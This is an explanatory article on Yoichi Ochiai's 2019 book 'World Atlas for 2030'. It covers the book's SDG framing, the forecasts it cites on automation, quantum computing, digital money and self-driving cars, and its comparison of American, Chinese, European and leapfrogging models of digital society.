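# Yoichi Ochiai's "World Atlas for 2030": digital rivalry among the great powers and a course for Japan

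## The book, its author and the Sustainable Development Goals

*2030年の世界地図帳* (2019), or "World Atlas for 2030", is a book by the Japanese media artist and computer scientist Yoichi Ochiai (落合陽一) on where technology and the world economy may be heading by 2030. Its subtitle translates as "a new economy, the SDGs and prospects for the future". United Nations members adopted the SDGs, or Sustainable Development Goals, in 2015 with a deadline of 2030. In the first chapter, Ochiai sorts the digital world into four "digital ideologies", or ways of organising digital technology, business and the state, and asks what Japan should do among them.

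### The author

Ochiai, the son of the international journalist Nobuhiko Ochiai, was 32 when the book came out. He studied media arts at the University of Tsukuba and took his doctorate at the University of Tokyo in 2015, becoming the first student in his graduate school to finish ahead of schedule. His thesis, "Graphics by Computational Acoustic Fields", was about making images with computer-controlled sound waves. That year he also founded a company, Pixie Dust Technologies, to develop products that use wave control, and returned to Tsukuba to open a laboratory. By 2017 he was an associate professor there and an assistant to the university's president. He also exhibited regularly as an artist and hosted a weekly discussion programme, which gave him an audience well outside computer science.

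From 2019 Ochiai also advised the government, sitting on the Cabinet Office's council for "moonshot" research goals and on working groups at the health and economy ministries. A book about national strategy was therefore less of a departure for him than for most acoustics researchers.

Digital Nature, the laboratory's name, is also Ochiai's term for surroundings where computers are so widespread that people stop distinguishing the artificial from the natural. 夢洲新産業・都市創造機構's *第5回夢洲新産業・都市創造セミナー* (2021), the report of an Osaka business seminar, gives the title of his lecture there as 自然化するデジタル, roughly "the digital becoming natural". He also applies the idea to art. People have always made local art from whatever their environment supplied, and he regards media art as the local art of an environment full of computers.

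Ochiai's company, Pixie Dust Technologies, listed on NASDAQ in 2023 and went private again a year later. At Expo 2025 in Osaka, he produced null², a pavilion covered in moving mirrors where visitors met digital doubles of themselves. His first novel came out in 2026. According to Real Sound's *1文字も書いていない？* (2026), an AI wrote it after training on 350 million characters of his personal data.

### Publication and contents

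The Tokyo publisher SB Creative released the 351-page book in November 2019 at 1,500 yen. The electronic edition is dated 14 November. Japan's National Diet Library classifies the book under futurology and sustainable development and lists its intended readership as general. The library also records an English title, "World Map Book for 2030", although the text is in Japanese. "World Atlas" is the closer translation because *chizuchō* is the ordinary Japanese word for an atlas.

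In its one-line description, the publisher says that Ochiai is speaking about the world and the future for the first time. The claim is promotional, but it fits the order of his books. Gentosha published *日本再興戦略* ("Japan Revival Strategy"), which dealt only with Japan, on 31 January 2018. The atlas came out less than two years later and places Japan among its competitors.

The library's table of contents for Ochiai's book runs as follows, in translation:

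- Introduction: "Where is the world of 2030 heading?"
- Chapter 1: "The future in 2030 and the four digital ideologies"
- Dialogue with Yosuke Yasuda: "Is sustainable economic development possible in the first place?"
- Chapter 2: "Can 'poverty' and 'inequality' be solved? Third-wave digital and the potential of the individual"
- Dialogue with Akira Ikegami (1): "What can be done for the poor regions of Africa?"

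The list ends there, but the number after Ikegami's name suggests that the book includes at least one more conversation with him later. "Third-wave digital" is one of the four ideologies, and its use in the title of chapter 2 links them to the book's discussion of poverty.

The chapter on technology and the powers that organise it is followed by a conversation with an economist, and the chapter on poverty by one with a journalist. Such dialogues are common in Japanese books for general readers. Here they also bring in growth economics and African development, subjects in which Ochiai had no professional standing.

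The book is heavily annotated for its type, with at least 95 notes to chapter 1 alone. One reader found the notes so numerous and so tiresome to look up from a printed page that, within about a week of publication, they posted the links for chapter 1 online as *【注釈リスト】2030年の世界地図帳*, a "list of notes".

### What the goals are

UN members adopted the SDGs at a summit in September 2015 as part of the 2030 Agenda for Sustainable Development. The 17 goals are divided into 169 targets and cover the years 2016 to 2030. Pencil's *2030年。日本はユートピアかディストピアか* (2022), a Japanese marketing company's paper on the country's prospects, describes them as the successors to the Millennium Development Goals of 2001. It stresses that the older goals were chiefly a programme for poor countries, while the SDGs also apply to rich ones, including Japan, under the pledge to "leave no one behind".

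A goal states a broad aim and its targets make it more exact. Goal 1, for instance, is to end poverty, and its first target is to eradicate extreme poverty, defined in the 2015 text as living on less than $1.25 a day, everywhere by 2030. Goal 10 is to reduce inequality within and among countries, and its first target is for the incomes of the poorest 40% of a population to grow faster than the national average. A country can lift everybody above the poverty line and still become more unequal if its richest citizens pull further ahead. Chapter 2 of Ochiai's book covers both subjects, since its title is a question about poverty and inequality.

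None of this binds a government in law. States report on their own progress, and each decides how to pursue the goals.

That freedom over means helps to explain why a book about technology can use the SDGs as its frame. A few targets concern technology directly, such as the one under goal 9 that called for affordable internet access in the least developed countries by 2020. Most specify a result but not how to reach it, so a writer can take a goal and ask what a new crop, payment system or source of energy might contribute. Technology forecasts tend to leave their dates vague, but the goals' 2030 deadline gave a writer in 2019 a span of eleven years and lets readers today check the forecasts. Because the same goals apply to Kenya and Japan, one book can discuss both without treating development as a matter for foreign aid alone.

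Other writers have gone further and argued that the goals depend on new technology. JICA's *Breakthrough* (2022), a book from Japan's international aid agency in which 15 experts examine "frontier technologies", holds that gradual improvement will not achieve the SDGs in time and that scientific breakthroughs could. It appeared after the pandemic had pushed the world further off course, when the case against gradualism was easier to make than in 2019. Its breakthroughs include changes in institutions as well as in products and services. Institutional changes are necessary because a cheap medical test does little for a village without a clinic, and a payment app can widen the gap between people who own a phone and those who do not. The paper by Pencil makes a more general reservation. It names five elements of society that may change by 2030, but adds that human nature will stay the same and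 will affect how every change, good or bad, takes place.

Ochiai's readers probably knew the goals already. In *サステイナブルな未来に向けて*, a Kwansei Gakuin University conversation from about the same time, Kaoru Nemoto, the head of the UN Information Centre in Japan, said that more private middle schools were including the SDGs in their entrance examinations and that cram schools had begun to teach them. Shunichi Murata, a former UN official for Asia and the Pacific, wanted the goals included in examinations at every stage up to university. Japanese companies were taking up the goals too. A book with "SDGs" in its subtitle therefore had a market in Japan among parents and managers as much as among people concerned with development.

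### The dialogue on growth

The library record lists the questions Ochiai discussed with his guests but not their answers. The questions are still substantial, and the one he put to Yasuda, an economist at Osaka University, reveals a tension within the SDGs.

Goal 8 is to promote economic growth, with a target of at least 7% a year in the least developed countries. Under the same goal, governments should try to "decouple" growth from environmental damage, so that output can rise without a matching rise in harm. An economy that grows by 7% a year from 2015 to 2030 ends up about 2.76 times its original size. To keep its total resource use level, it must cut the amount it uses per unit of output by about 64%. At 1% a year, which is nearer to Japan's pace, the economy grows by 16% over the same period and the necessary cut is about 14%.

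Whether this is possible depends a good deal on whose growth is in question. Optimists point to falling solar power prices and to services that need little material. Sceptics reply that people often spend the savings from efficiency on more consumption, and that slowing the rise in emissions does not stop it. The difficulty is greater for poor countries, which need more roads, housing and electricity whatever happens to efficiency elsewhere.

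In a separate talk, Yasuda went beyond efficiency and questioned the use of money as the single measure of what people contribute. He suggested using several measures side by side. He imagined regional economies, each with its own token, and wanted to make exchange between the tokens awkward because he thought easy exchange would soon convert every token into world money, and every kind of ability back into income. Economists usually recommend the opposite, one large market with as little friction as possible. He also foresaw people competing over how much they give, whereas economics normally assumes that they compete to gain.

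If development means more than income, a region might develop without using ever more material, which would ease part of the conflict within goal 8. But poor regions often need goods that only outsiders sell, such as medicines and machinery, and the proposal's hard-to-exchange currency would make these harder to buy. The proposal also fits poorly with large digital platforms, which grow by joining markets together. Yasuda put forward these ideas on another occasion, so they don't show where the two agreed or disagreed in the conversation with Ochiai.

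### The dialogue on Africa

Ikegami came to the book as a former reporter for the public broadcaster NHK. He is known in Japan for explaining the news on television in plain words, and he has written about the SDGs for children. His *世界がぐっと近くなる SDGsとボクらをつなぐ本* explains the 17 goals with comics and diagrams and tries to persuade children that a distant country's problem is also their own.

His first dialogue with Ochiai is about help for Africa's poor regions, a subject that follows from chapter 2's stress on digital tools and the individual. One attraction of such tools is leapfrogging, the adoption of a new technology without first building the older one. For example, people can send money by phone in places where few have ever had a bank account. This gives an individual trader or farmer something useful before the state has built much.

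An individual with a phone cannot solve some of Africa's problems. JICA's *Challenges and possibilities of Africa* (2024), an interview on the work of the UN Development Programme, puts dependence on imports first. Africa has many of the minerals the world most needs, yet it imports too much of its food, energy and fertiliser, and the pandemic, the war in Ukraine and climate change have made that dependence more dangerous. A mobile payment can help a farmer buy fertiliser but does not lower its price when a war interrupts the supply. To protect themselves from such price rises, African countries need factories, power stations and transport, which take capital and years to build. The interview treats control over basic supplies as a condition for Africa to own its development.

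## The technology forecasts and the sources behind them

The notes to chapter 1 show where much of the book's material on 2030 came from. The list of links for readers has a few gaps and leads mostly to companies, consultants and Japanese ministries. It includes only three scientific papers, two in *Nature* and one in *Science Advances*. A link shows that Ochiai consulted a source or wanted readers to look it up, but not that he agreed with it, so the forecasts below are attributed to the people who made them.

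### What the sources can support

The first three notes cite Amazon's results, Brazil's government budget and Facebook's results, presumably because Ochiai was comparing the size of companies and states. These figures are reliable, but they are for 2018 and 2019.

At least six notes lead to Gartner, an American consultancy known for its "hype cycle", a curve of public expectations over time. A new technology climbs to a "peak of inflated expectations", drops into a "trough of disillusionment" and, if it survives, rises slowly to a plateau of routine use. Gartner's analysts place each technology on the curve by judgement and estimate its time to the plateau in broad bands, such as five to ten years. The August 2019 curve is a good record of what excited the industry then, but a weak forecast, since nobody can measure expectation on a fixed scale. Its AI entries included explainable AI and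 generative adversarial networks, a method of making images, but not the large language models that dominated the field three years later.

IBM's "5 in 5" is a list of five technologies that its researchers expect to change daily life within five years. Another six notes cite it. The deadline makes these predictions easier to check than a position on Gartner's curve. However, IBM sells some of the technologies it predicts. The 2018 list included quantum computing, and the 2019 list was about food.

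Government plans are harder to judge as forecasts because a government can help bring about what it announces. The notes cite the outline of Japan's science and technology plan for 2016 to 2020 and papers from the ministries of health, industry and transport. A date in such a plan is a policy target, often backed by funding, and officials have reasons to make it ambitious.

Japan also publishes official forecasts based on surveys of experts. MEXT (2020), the science ministry's annual white paper, includes a table of such forecasts, but it appeared too late for the book's notes. For each technology, the table gives the year it will become technically possible, the later year it will be in use in society, and the SDGs it might serve. For software that extracts wanted information from free text or conversation, the dates are 2026 and 2029. Language models could do this several years before 2026.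 For the replacement of all printed books by electronic ones, the dates are 2028 and 2032. That now looks far too early. The obstacle was never technical, and the experts overestimated people's willingness to give up paper.

The notes cite announcements by the tractor makers Kubota and Yanmar, by Canon about its vegetable factory, and by the meat-substitute firm Impossible Foods. Such announcements can establish that a product or prototype exists, but they seldom give the cost or the number of buyers. Another note refers to Cartivator, a group of volunteer engineers who hoped to light the 2020 Olympic flame in Tokyo from a flying car. The Games were delayed until 2021, and the tennis player Naomi Osaka lit the flame on foot.

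The UN's population projections are the safest source in the list for 2030, because everyone who will be over eleven that year was already alive when the book came out. In 2019 the UN expected about 8.5 billion people in 2030, and its 2024 revision changed the figure by less than 1%. A 2015 University College London news page is at the other extreme, because it reports a study's prediction that nobody under 80 would be dying of cancer by 2050, which nothing that happens by 2030 can settle.

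### Jobs

*The Future of Employment* (2013), by the Oxford researchers Frey and Osborne, put 47% of US employment at high risk of computerisation. It is the best-known forecast in the chapter (notes 75 to 77). In its case study for the REF, Britain's assessment of university research, Oxford credits them with rekindling a worldwide debate about automation. Universities write these case studies to win credit for their influence, but this claim is fair. In Japan, the Nomura Research Institute worked with Osborne on a similar estimate and arrived at 49% in 2015.

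Frey and Osborne began with O\*NET, a US Labor Department database of what each occupation involves, and kept 702 occupations covering 138 million jobs. They and a group of machine-learning researchers hand-labelled the 70 occupations they were most confident about. They gave an occupation a 1 if computer-controlled equipment could do all its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 if not.

They then took nine O\*NET variables for abilities or conditions that they thought machines would struggle with:

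- **Perception and manipulation:** finger dexterity, manual dexterity, and work in cramped spaces
- **Creative intelligence:** originality and fine arts
- **Social intelligence:** social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and caring for others

A statistical model, called a Gaussian process classifier, learned how the 70 labels varied with these nine scores. It gave each of the 702 occupations a value *f*, which works as a score for how automatable the occupation is, and a logistic function turned that into a probability:

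P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

An *f* of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and an *f* of about 0.85 gives 70%. The researchers counted occupations above 70% as high-risk and those below 30% as low-risk, according to American Action Forum's *Understanding Job Loss Predictions from Artificial Intelligence*. The high-risk occupations accounted for 47% of the jobs, or about 65 million.

The 47% figure is the share of American workers in occupations that resemble the ones the researchers had marked as automatable, not a prediction that 47% of jobs will disappear. Frey and Osborne used the jobs that existed in 2010, left out any new ones that technology might create, and said they were not forecasting how the mix of occupations would change. They gave a loose time span of "perhaps a decade or two".

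To test the model, they trained it on half of the labelled occupations and had it predict the labels of the rest, repeating this with 100 random splits. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.894, against 0.827 for a simpler linear model. This is good evidence that the hand labels were consistent with the nine variables, but it can't show that the labels were right, since experts who share a mistaken view of what is hard for machines will be consistent too.

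The main objection concerns the use of whole occupations. Yasuo Tanabe (2019), in *AI、IoT時代の雇用大ミスマッチにどう対応するか*, a paper on mismatches between workers and jobs, reports that researchers in Germany broke jobs down into tasks and got 9% for the United States instead of 47%. The main difference is that Frey and Osborne gave everyone with the same job title the same risk, while the German team used a survey of what individual workers did. A bookkeeper who spends half her day with clients, for example, is harder to replace than one who doesn't. Tanabe repeats a Japanese research institute's explanation that the lower estimate counts a job as lost only if machines can take over every task in it, but Frey and Osborne also applied that rule when they labelled their 70 occupations. The objection is a strong one against the 47% figure, though the 9% figure rests on the same early judgements about what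 computers could do.

Some of those judgements now look wrong. Frey and Osborne thought creative and social work would resist automation for a decade or two, and pointed out that chat programs kept failing to pass as human in an annual competition. Language models have since become fluent in conversation and competent at many kinds of writing, while robots still struggle in cluttered homes. Frey and Osborne did better on software, where they expected that algorithms might soon do much of an engineer's work. They also placed most office support jobs in the high-risk group.

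Recent American data show an effect on hiring more clearly than on layoffs. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses monthly records from the payroll company ADP up to September 2025. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to less exposed ones, while experienced workers' employment remained steady. The researchers controlled for shocks to individual firms, and the result held when they excluded technology companies. The fall was concentrated where AI replaces labour instead of assisting it, as one would expect if AI were the cause.

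In *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, Kaymak (2026) found that unemployment has also risen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, especially among the young. People in these occupations take longer to find new jobs than before, but they aren't losing jobs any faster.

The total effect is harder to measure. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports an estimate by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the trend of 2005 to 2019 implied, a shortfall of about 4.5%. White-collar employment has dropped by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The estimate depends on the old trend being the right comparison, and the researchers who made it warn that part of the gap may be due to higher interest rates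 and the end of the pandemic hiring boom, both of which came at about the same time as ChatGPT.

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no significant rise in unemployment among new graduates, the group that people worry about most. They compared unemployment in June, July and August 2026, when new graduates enter the job market, with earlier summers, and compared new graduates with older graduates and young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but weren't counted as unemployed raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate did not increase significantly in 2026 either. Three months of survey data could easily miss a modest effect, and a graduate who settles for a job in a café counts as employed. Still, the result rules out the sudden jump that some executives had predicted.

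Thirteen years after the Oxford paper, the visible change is a few per cent of white-collar jobs and a harder start for some young workers. This is much closer to the 9% estimate than to the 47% one, although neither estimate counted expected job losses and the technology is still improving quickly. American figures also do not transfer easily to Japan, where the workforce is shrinking. Tanabe cites a 2018 forecast by the Mitsubishi Research Institute that in 2030 Japan would have too many clerical and factory workers and 1.7 million too few professionals.

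Ochiai set out his view in an earlier book, *デジタルネイチャー* ("Digital Nature"), which Tanabe quotes at length. He wrote that AI engineers, not AI itself, would take the jobs of existing professionals as computer scientists moved into every field. He also expected society to divide between people who do short, simple work under a machine's instructions and live on something like a basic income, and people who use computers and investors' money to create new things. Tanabe found this division too simple and doubted that it dealt properly with inequality or old age. The prediction about engineers looks less secure today, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues list software engineering among the occupations most exposed to AI.

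### Quantum computing

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, which are either 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits, which can be in a combination of both states, allowing much faster methods for certain problems. Note 30 cites the *Nature* paper in which Google's researchers announced in October 2019, three weeks before the book came out, that they had reached "quantum supremacy". The term meant that their machine had done something no ordinary computer could do in a reasonable time.

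The machine, Sycamore, had 53 working qubits. The researchers ran random sequences of operations on it and sampled the results. They chose this task because it is hard to simulate, not for its practical use. Sycamore took 200 seconds to produce a million samples, and Google estimated that the fastest supercomputer of the day would need 10,000 years to do the same.

The same note links to a report of IBM's objection. IBM's researchers said the supercomputer could finish in two and a half days if it used its hard disks as well as its working memory. A full description of 53 qubits needs 2^53 numbers, about nine quadrillion, which would just fit in that storage. Each extra qubit doubles the storage needed, so IBM's method would have failed with two or three more. The objection undermined Google's figure of 10,000 years but not the larger point about growth.

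Ordinary computers later caught up with Sycamore through better methods. In 2022 Chinese physicists reproduced the sampling task in about 15 hours on 512 graphics processors, and by 2024 another team had beaten Sycamore's time. Google had meanwhile built a better chip, the 105-qubit Willow, which it announced in December 2024. Researchers used Willow to show that errors could fall as they used more qubits to protect each piece of information, a requirement for any large quantum computer. In October 2025 Google reported a physics calculation that ran 13,000 times faster on Willow than on a leading supercomputer, and this time another quantum computer could check the answer.

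Quantum computing has advanced in the laboratory, but IBM's forecast for everyday use was wrong. In its 2018 "5 in 5" list, cited in notes 33 and 34, IBM predicted that quantum computing would be mainstream within five years. In 2023 it was still a research tool. IBM now plans a large error-corrected machine for 2029, so practical use may begin close to the book's target year of 2030.

### Digital money

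Note 35 cites the website of Libra, the digital currency that Facebook announced in June 2019 and planned to launch in the first half of 2020. A reserve of several national currencies and government bonds was meant to keep its value steady, and a Geneva-based association of companies was to run it. Facebook presented Libra as a service for the 1.7 billion adults without a bank account. Facebook had more than two billion users and could have put the currency on their phones almost at once.

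That reach alarmed finance ministers and central bankers, who feared losing control of money and asked who would stop money laundering or repay users in a panic. PayPal left the project in early October 2019, and Visa, Mastercard, Stripe and eBay followed within days. By the time the book went on sale in November, Libra had lost its most important payment partners.

In April 2020 the association made concessions, proposing separate coins, each tied to one currency, alongside a reduced version of the original coin. It renamed the project Diem that December and later moved it to the United States, hoping to issue a dollar coin through Silvergate, a Californian bank. American regulators never approved the plan. In January 2022 the association sold its technology to Silvergate for about $182 million without having launched a coin, and the bank closed the following year.

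The idea behind Libra outlived the project. Other companies' dollar-backed coins kept growing, the United States passed a law to regulate them in July 2025, and a Japanese company, JPYC, launched a yen coin that October. These coins are tied to existing national currencies, whereas Libra's first design would have created a new unit of money. Engineers had little trouble building Libra, but it failed because it never got political permission, an obstacle that a technology forecast can easily overlook.

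### Self-driving cars

At Level 3 of automated driving, the car drives itself in certain conditions, but a person must take over when asked. At Level 4, it needs no human driver within a defined area or set of conditions. The Japanese government's plan of June 2019, cited in notes 26 and 79, set targets for both levels. Private cars were to reach Level 3 on motorways by about 2020 and Level 4 by about 2025. Driverless Level 4 transport services were to start in limited areas by about 2020.

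Honda came close to the first target with a Level 3 car in March 2021, but its automated driving worked only in slow motorway traffic, and Honda leased out just 100 of the cars. The first Level 4 service began in Eiheiji, Fukui prefecture, in May 2023, after a change in the law. Its small carts run at 12 km/h along about two kilometres of a former railway line. The service meets the wording of the 2020 target, but three years late and in about the easiest conditions available. No carmaker was selling a Level 4 private car in Japan at the end of 2025.

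American companies had promised more. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the next year. Tesla began a small service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car. General Motors' subsidiary Cruise planned to open a robotaxi service in San Francisco in 2019 but missed the date. It lost its permit in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and GM stopped funding the service in December 2024.

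Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, went more slowly and succeeded. It opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and by early 2026 was providing about 400,000 paid rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. In China, Baidu reported 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025. Waymo's service spreads city by city because it relies on detailed maps prepared in advance, an approach that Frey and Osborne had described in 2013 as a way to simplify navigation. Japan's roadmap rightly began with limited areas, but the large services developed in foreign cities, and Waymo started mapping Tokyo in 2025 with human drivers at the wheel.

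## The four models of digital society that the book compares

Ochiai's "digital ideologies" differ in who controls a technology and the data it produces. For example, Waymo's and Baidu's robotaxis do much the same job under different data rules. Waymo keeps what its cameras record in San Francisco, and the police generally need a warrant to get it. China treats detailed road maps as a matter of national security and lets only licensed companies make them.

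The library's table of contents names only one of the four models, "third-wave digital". The other three appear to be American, Chinese and European, which would leave Japan outside the scheme. Because the table of contents does not define the models, the descriptions below cover how they worked around 2019. The weaknesses are ones that events and other researchers have exposed, not Ochiai's own judgments.

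The division was already familiar in Tokyo when the book came out. The programme for Digital Garage's 2019 conference *How to Build a Data Ecosystem*, held five months earlier, listed the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, alongside China's "uniquely evolving" ecosystem and Japan's "information banks". An information bank is a company that looks after people's data under contract and passes it to other businesses on terms those people have accepted. Few people used information banks, although a writer could have presented them as a Japanese model.

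### American platforms

In the American model, private companies collect the data, usually in return for a free service, and decide within broad limits what to do with it. Facebook earned about 98% of its 2018 revenue from advertising. Each new user made the service more useful to the others and gave Facebook more information for targeting advertisements. The income paid for new services that brought in more users. Most of the profit went to shareholders and well-paid staff.

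Congress helped the companies by regulating them lightly. A 1996 law spares websites most liability for what their users post, and the United States had no general federal privacy law in 2019. The main checks on the companies were competitors, courts and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In July 2019 the FTC fined Facebook a record $5 billion, about 9% of its revenue the previous year, for breaking earlier privacy promises. Facebook's share price rose on the news, evidently because investors had feared something worse than a fine, such as a ban on the way the company made its money.

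The reader's list of links for chapter 1 covers the American model better than the other three. Besides the Amazon and Facebook results, it includes Alphabet's 2016 letter to shareholders, in which Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, predicted a move from a "mobile first" world to an "AI first" one. The list has no link to the GDPR, a Chinese payment company or M-Pesa, Kenya's mobile money service.

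### Chinese companies and the state

In China too, private companies built the digital services, mainly Alibaba and Tencent. The government blocked Google and Facebook, regulated their domestic rivals lightly for years and let the rivals' founders become very rich. The term "state-led" therefore describes the government's final authority over these services better than it describes how they were built.

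Two laws that took effect in 2017 give the Chinese state some of its power over data. The Cybersecurity Law requires operators of critical systems to store personal data inside China, and the National Intelligence Law obliges organisations to assist intelligence work. A Chinese company that refused to comply could not count on an independent court to hear its case. The privacy law that China passed in 2021 restricts companies in ways similar to the GDPR but gives government bodies much more freedom to use personal data.

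China's "social credit" is a mix of blacklists, local experiments and commercial loyalty schemes. Many of the blacklists are for companies and people who ignore court judgments. There is no single national score for every citizen, though Western accounts often describe one.

The model's drawback for business became obvious a year after the book came out. In November 2020 regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, which runs the payment app Alipay and had expected to raise more than $34 billion, two days before trading was due to start. Its founder, Jack Ma, had recently criticised financial regulators in public. Regulators had sound reasons to worry about Ant's lending, but other founders could see from the timing that the state could change the terms at short notice.

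### European rules

Europe had no platform firm of comparable size, and its influence came from law. Under the GDPR, a company needs one of six legal grounds to use personal data, such as consent or the need to fulfil a contract. People can demand a copy of their data, have it corrected, have it deleted in some circumstances or take it to a competitor. Companies may still collect data and profit from it, but national regulators can fine those that break the rules up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

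The law also covers foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU. In 2012, the legal scholar Anu Bradford described how such rules spread and called this the "Brussels effect". It needs five conditions: a large market, officials able to enforce the rules, the will to make them strict, a target that cannot easily move away, and a product that is costly to make in separate versions. The fourth condition usually holds because European consumers can't easily move abroad just to use a website.

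The GDPR had more influence abroad through governments than through Facebook. Shortly before the law took effect, Facebook moved about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from contracts with its Irish subsidiary to American terms. Japan, however, added special protections for European data to obtain a January 2019 agreement that lets data flow freely between Japan and the EU.

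Strict rules can also help the companies they are meant to restrain. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied the outside suppliers, such as advertising and analytics firms, that websites used before and after the GDPR. Websites cut their number of suppliers by 15% in the first week. They mostly dropped small ones, and Google's relative position improved. A website that fears a fine has reason to keep large suppliers, which have more legal staff.

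Europe and the SDGs are connected in practice because the EU has turned some of the goals' voluntary aims into duties for companies, though neither of the chapter titles in the library's list links the two. From 2018, for example, large listed companies had to publish reports on their environmental and social effects. No law required a Japanese manufacturer to follow the SDGs, but it could not ignore its European customers' requests for emissions figures.

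### Third-wave digital

The fourth model appears to rest on leapfrogging in developing countries. JICA charts show how this could happen in Africa. Between 2005 and 2018, mobile subscriptions in sub-Saharan Africa rose from about 12 to 76 per 100 people, but only about 24% of the population used the internet, so a service for this market had to work on a basic phone.

The Kenyan operator Safaricom launched M-Pesa in 2007. Customers paid cash to a local agent, often a shopkeeper, and received the same amount as a balance, which they could send to others through a simple phone menu. Safaricom collected the payment records and most of the fees. In 2019 the Kenyan state owned 35% of the company and the British group Vodafone, with its South African subsidiary, owned about 40%, so the profits went partly to the state and partly to foreign shareholders.

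NIRA (2019), a Tokyo research institute, published a Kenyan estimate that mobile money had lifted "at least two or three percent" of households out of poverty. The lower figure matches a 2016 study by the economists Tavneet Suri and William Jack. They compared places where the number of M-Pesa agents had grown quickly with places where it had grown slowly, and estimated that the service had lifted 194,000 households, or 2% of the total, out of poverty. Households headed by women gained most.

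Milford Bateman and two colleagues objected in 2019 that the study neglected failed businesses, growing debt and the profits that left the country. Debt was a real problem. M-Shwari, a loan service that used customers' phone and payment records to judge whether they would repay, charged 7.5% for a 30-day loan, or 90% a year before compounding. The estimate measured household consumption, so the objection does not refute it, but the same data could both help a poor customer and expose her to expensive credit. Kenya had no general data protection law until November 2019, and Safaricom had almost no competition in mobile money.

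Leapfrogging has worked better for payments than for development as a whole. According to Brookings' *Leveraging AI and emerging technologies to unlock Africa's potential* (2025), Africa is on track to meet less than 6% of the SDGs by 2030. The Institute for Security Studies' *Leapfrogging*, a forecasting project on Africa, considers small-scale renewable power and wider internet access, but its combined scenario adds roads, ports, railways and airports.

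### One payment in four systems

Suppose a customer used her phone in late 2019 to pay a market trader about $10, or 1,000 shillings in Kenya. The charges are typical for a small trader and rounded to the nearest cent.

| Model | Method | Charge | Who holds a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | Credit card through Apple Pay and a Square card reader | $0.36 | Bank, card network, Square |
| Chinese | Alipay code | Up to $0.06 | Alipay, state-supervised clearing house |
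| European | Debit card through Apple Pay and a SumUp card reader | About $0.18 | Bank, card network, SumUp |
| Third-wave | M-Pesa transfer | About $0.15, plus $0.28 to withdraw the cash | Safaricom |

In the American payment, the phone sends a substitute for the card number. Square passes the request through the card network to the customer's bank, which approves it and takes a large part of the fee. The fee covers credit and fraud protection as well as the transfer.

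Alipay could charge little because payments brought it customers for loans and investments. Since 2018 China's central bank has required payment companies to send payments involving a bank account through a central clearing house, which lets officials see money flows that were previously inside private systems.

The European customer has the strongest rights over the record, and a 2015 EU law limits her bank's share of the fee to 0.2%, or two cents. But her payment probably goes through Visa or Mastercard, which handle more than 60% of card payments in the euro area. Even in 2019, the European model often meant applying European rules to systems run by American companies.

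M-Pesa is the most expensive of the four if the trader wants cash, at a total of 4.3%. If she spends the balance by phone, she avoids the withdrawal charge but may pay a fee to transfer the money. The alternatives that mattered to her were carrying cash or sending it home by bus, both of which took time and risked theft.

### Three empires and a disputed fourth

The best-known version of the division, Bradford's *Digital Empires* (2023), came four years after Ochiai's. It treats the United States, China and the EU as the three powers with both the ambition and the means to shape the digital world beyond their borders. An Oxford University Press infographic about the book, *The three empires of our digital world* (2023), labels their models market-driven, state-driven and rights-driven.

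Bradford's models closely match the first three of Ochiai's apparent categories. She leaves out a third-wave model because her test is power over other countries, and countries like Kenya do not set rules for others. Including poorer countries makes Ochiai's scheme more useful for a book about the SDGs, but it also mixes two kinds of category. The American, Chinese and European models differ over who has control, whereas leapfrogging describes how a country acquires technology and is compatible with any of the three.

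Several of the models overlap in Kenya. The payment service M-Pesa came out of a British company's project and has run on a platform from the Chinese company Huawei since 2015. The data protection law that Kenya passed in the month the book was published borrows heavily from the EU's GDPR.

Other writers have chosen a different fourth model. FreedomLab's *The Battle of Stacks* suggests a decentralised "stack", or set of technologies that work together, as a possible rival to the three powers. India's public digital infrastructure is a more developed alternative. Its payment system, UPI, lets customers of different participating banks pay each other through a choice of apps, and small merchants generally pay no fee. A non-profit company set up by the central bank and commercial banks runs the shared network. UPI handled about 20 billion payments in August 2025, far more than any decentralised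 system.

India's model addresses a weakness of M-Pesa, in which one company owned both the network and the service, but it has not prevented concentration among the apps. PhonePe, which Walmart controls, and Google Pay together carry about 80% of UPI payments. India has postponed a 30% limit on any one app's share because enforcing it would mean turning customers away.

Bradford also describes two conflicts, one between governments and one between governments and technology companies. This is more useful than a list of models, because a government may want to restrain a company at home but need it abroad. Huq (2025), in *The Geopolitics of Digital Regulation*, finds the American government in that position and argues that the competing pressures can produce convoluted and even perverse regulation. American officials, for instance, have tried to break up Google while counting on it to keep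 the country ahead of China in AI.

### How the models have mixed

Raustiala (2024), in *Democracies and Autocracies Compete to Rule the Digital World*, points out that private actors in California largely created the digital world, which gave American companies the most say in how to regulate it. Europe still depends on these companies. Synergy Research Group estimated in 2025 that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had 70% of Europe's market for cloud services (computing and storage rented over the internet), while European providers had 15%.

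A 2018 American law weakens the GDPR by letting courts order American companies to produce data they control, even when the servers are abroad. In June 2025 a French senator asked Microsoft France's legal director, under oath, to guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the American authorities without France's consent. The director said he couldn't, but added that this had never happened. European regulators can fine Microsoft for breaching the GDPR, but Europe can't quickly replace the company.

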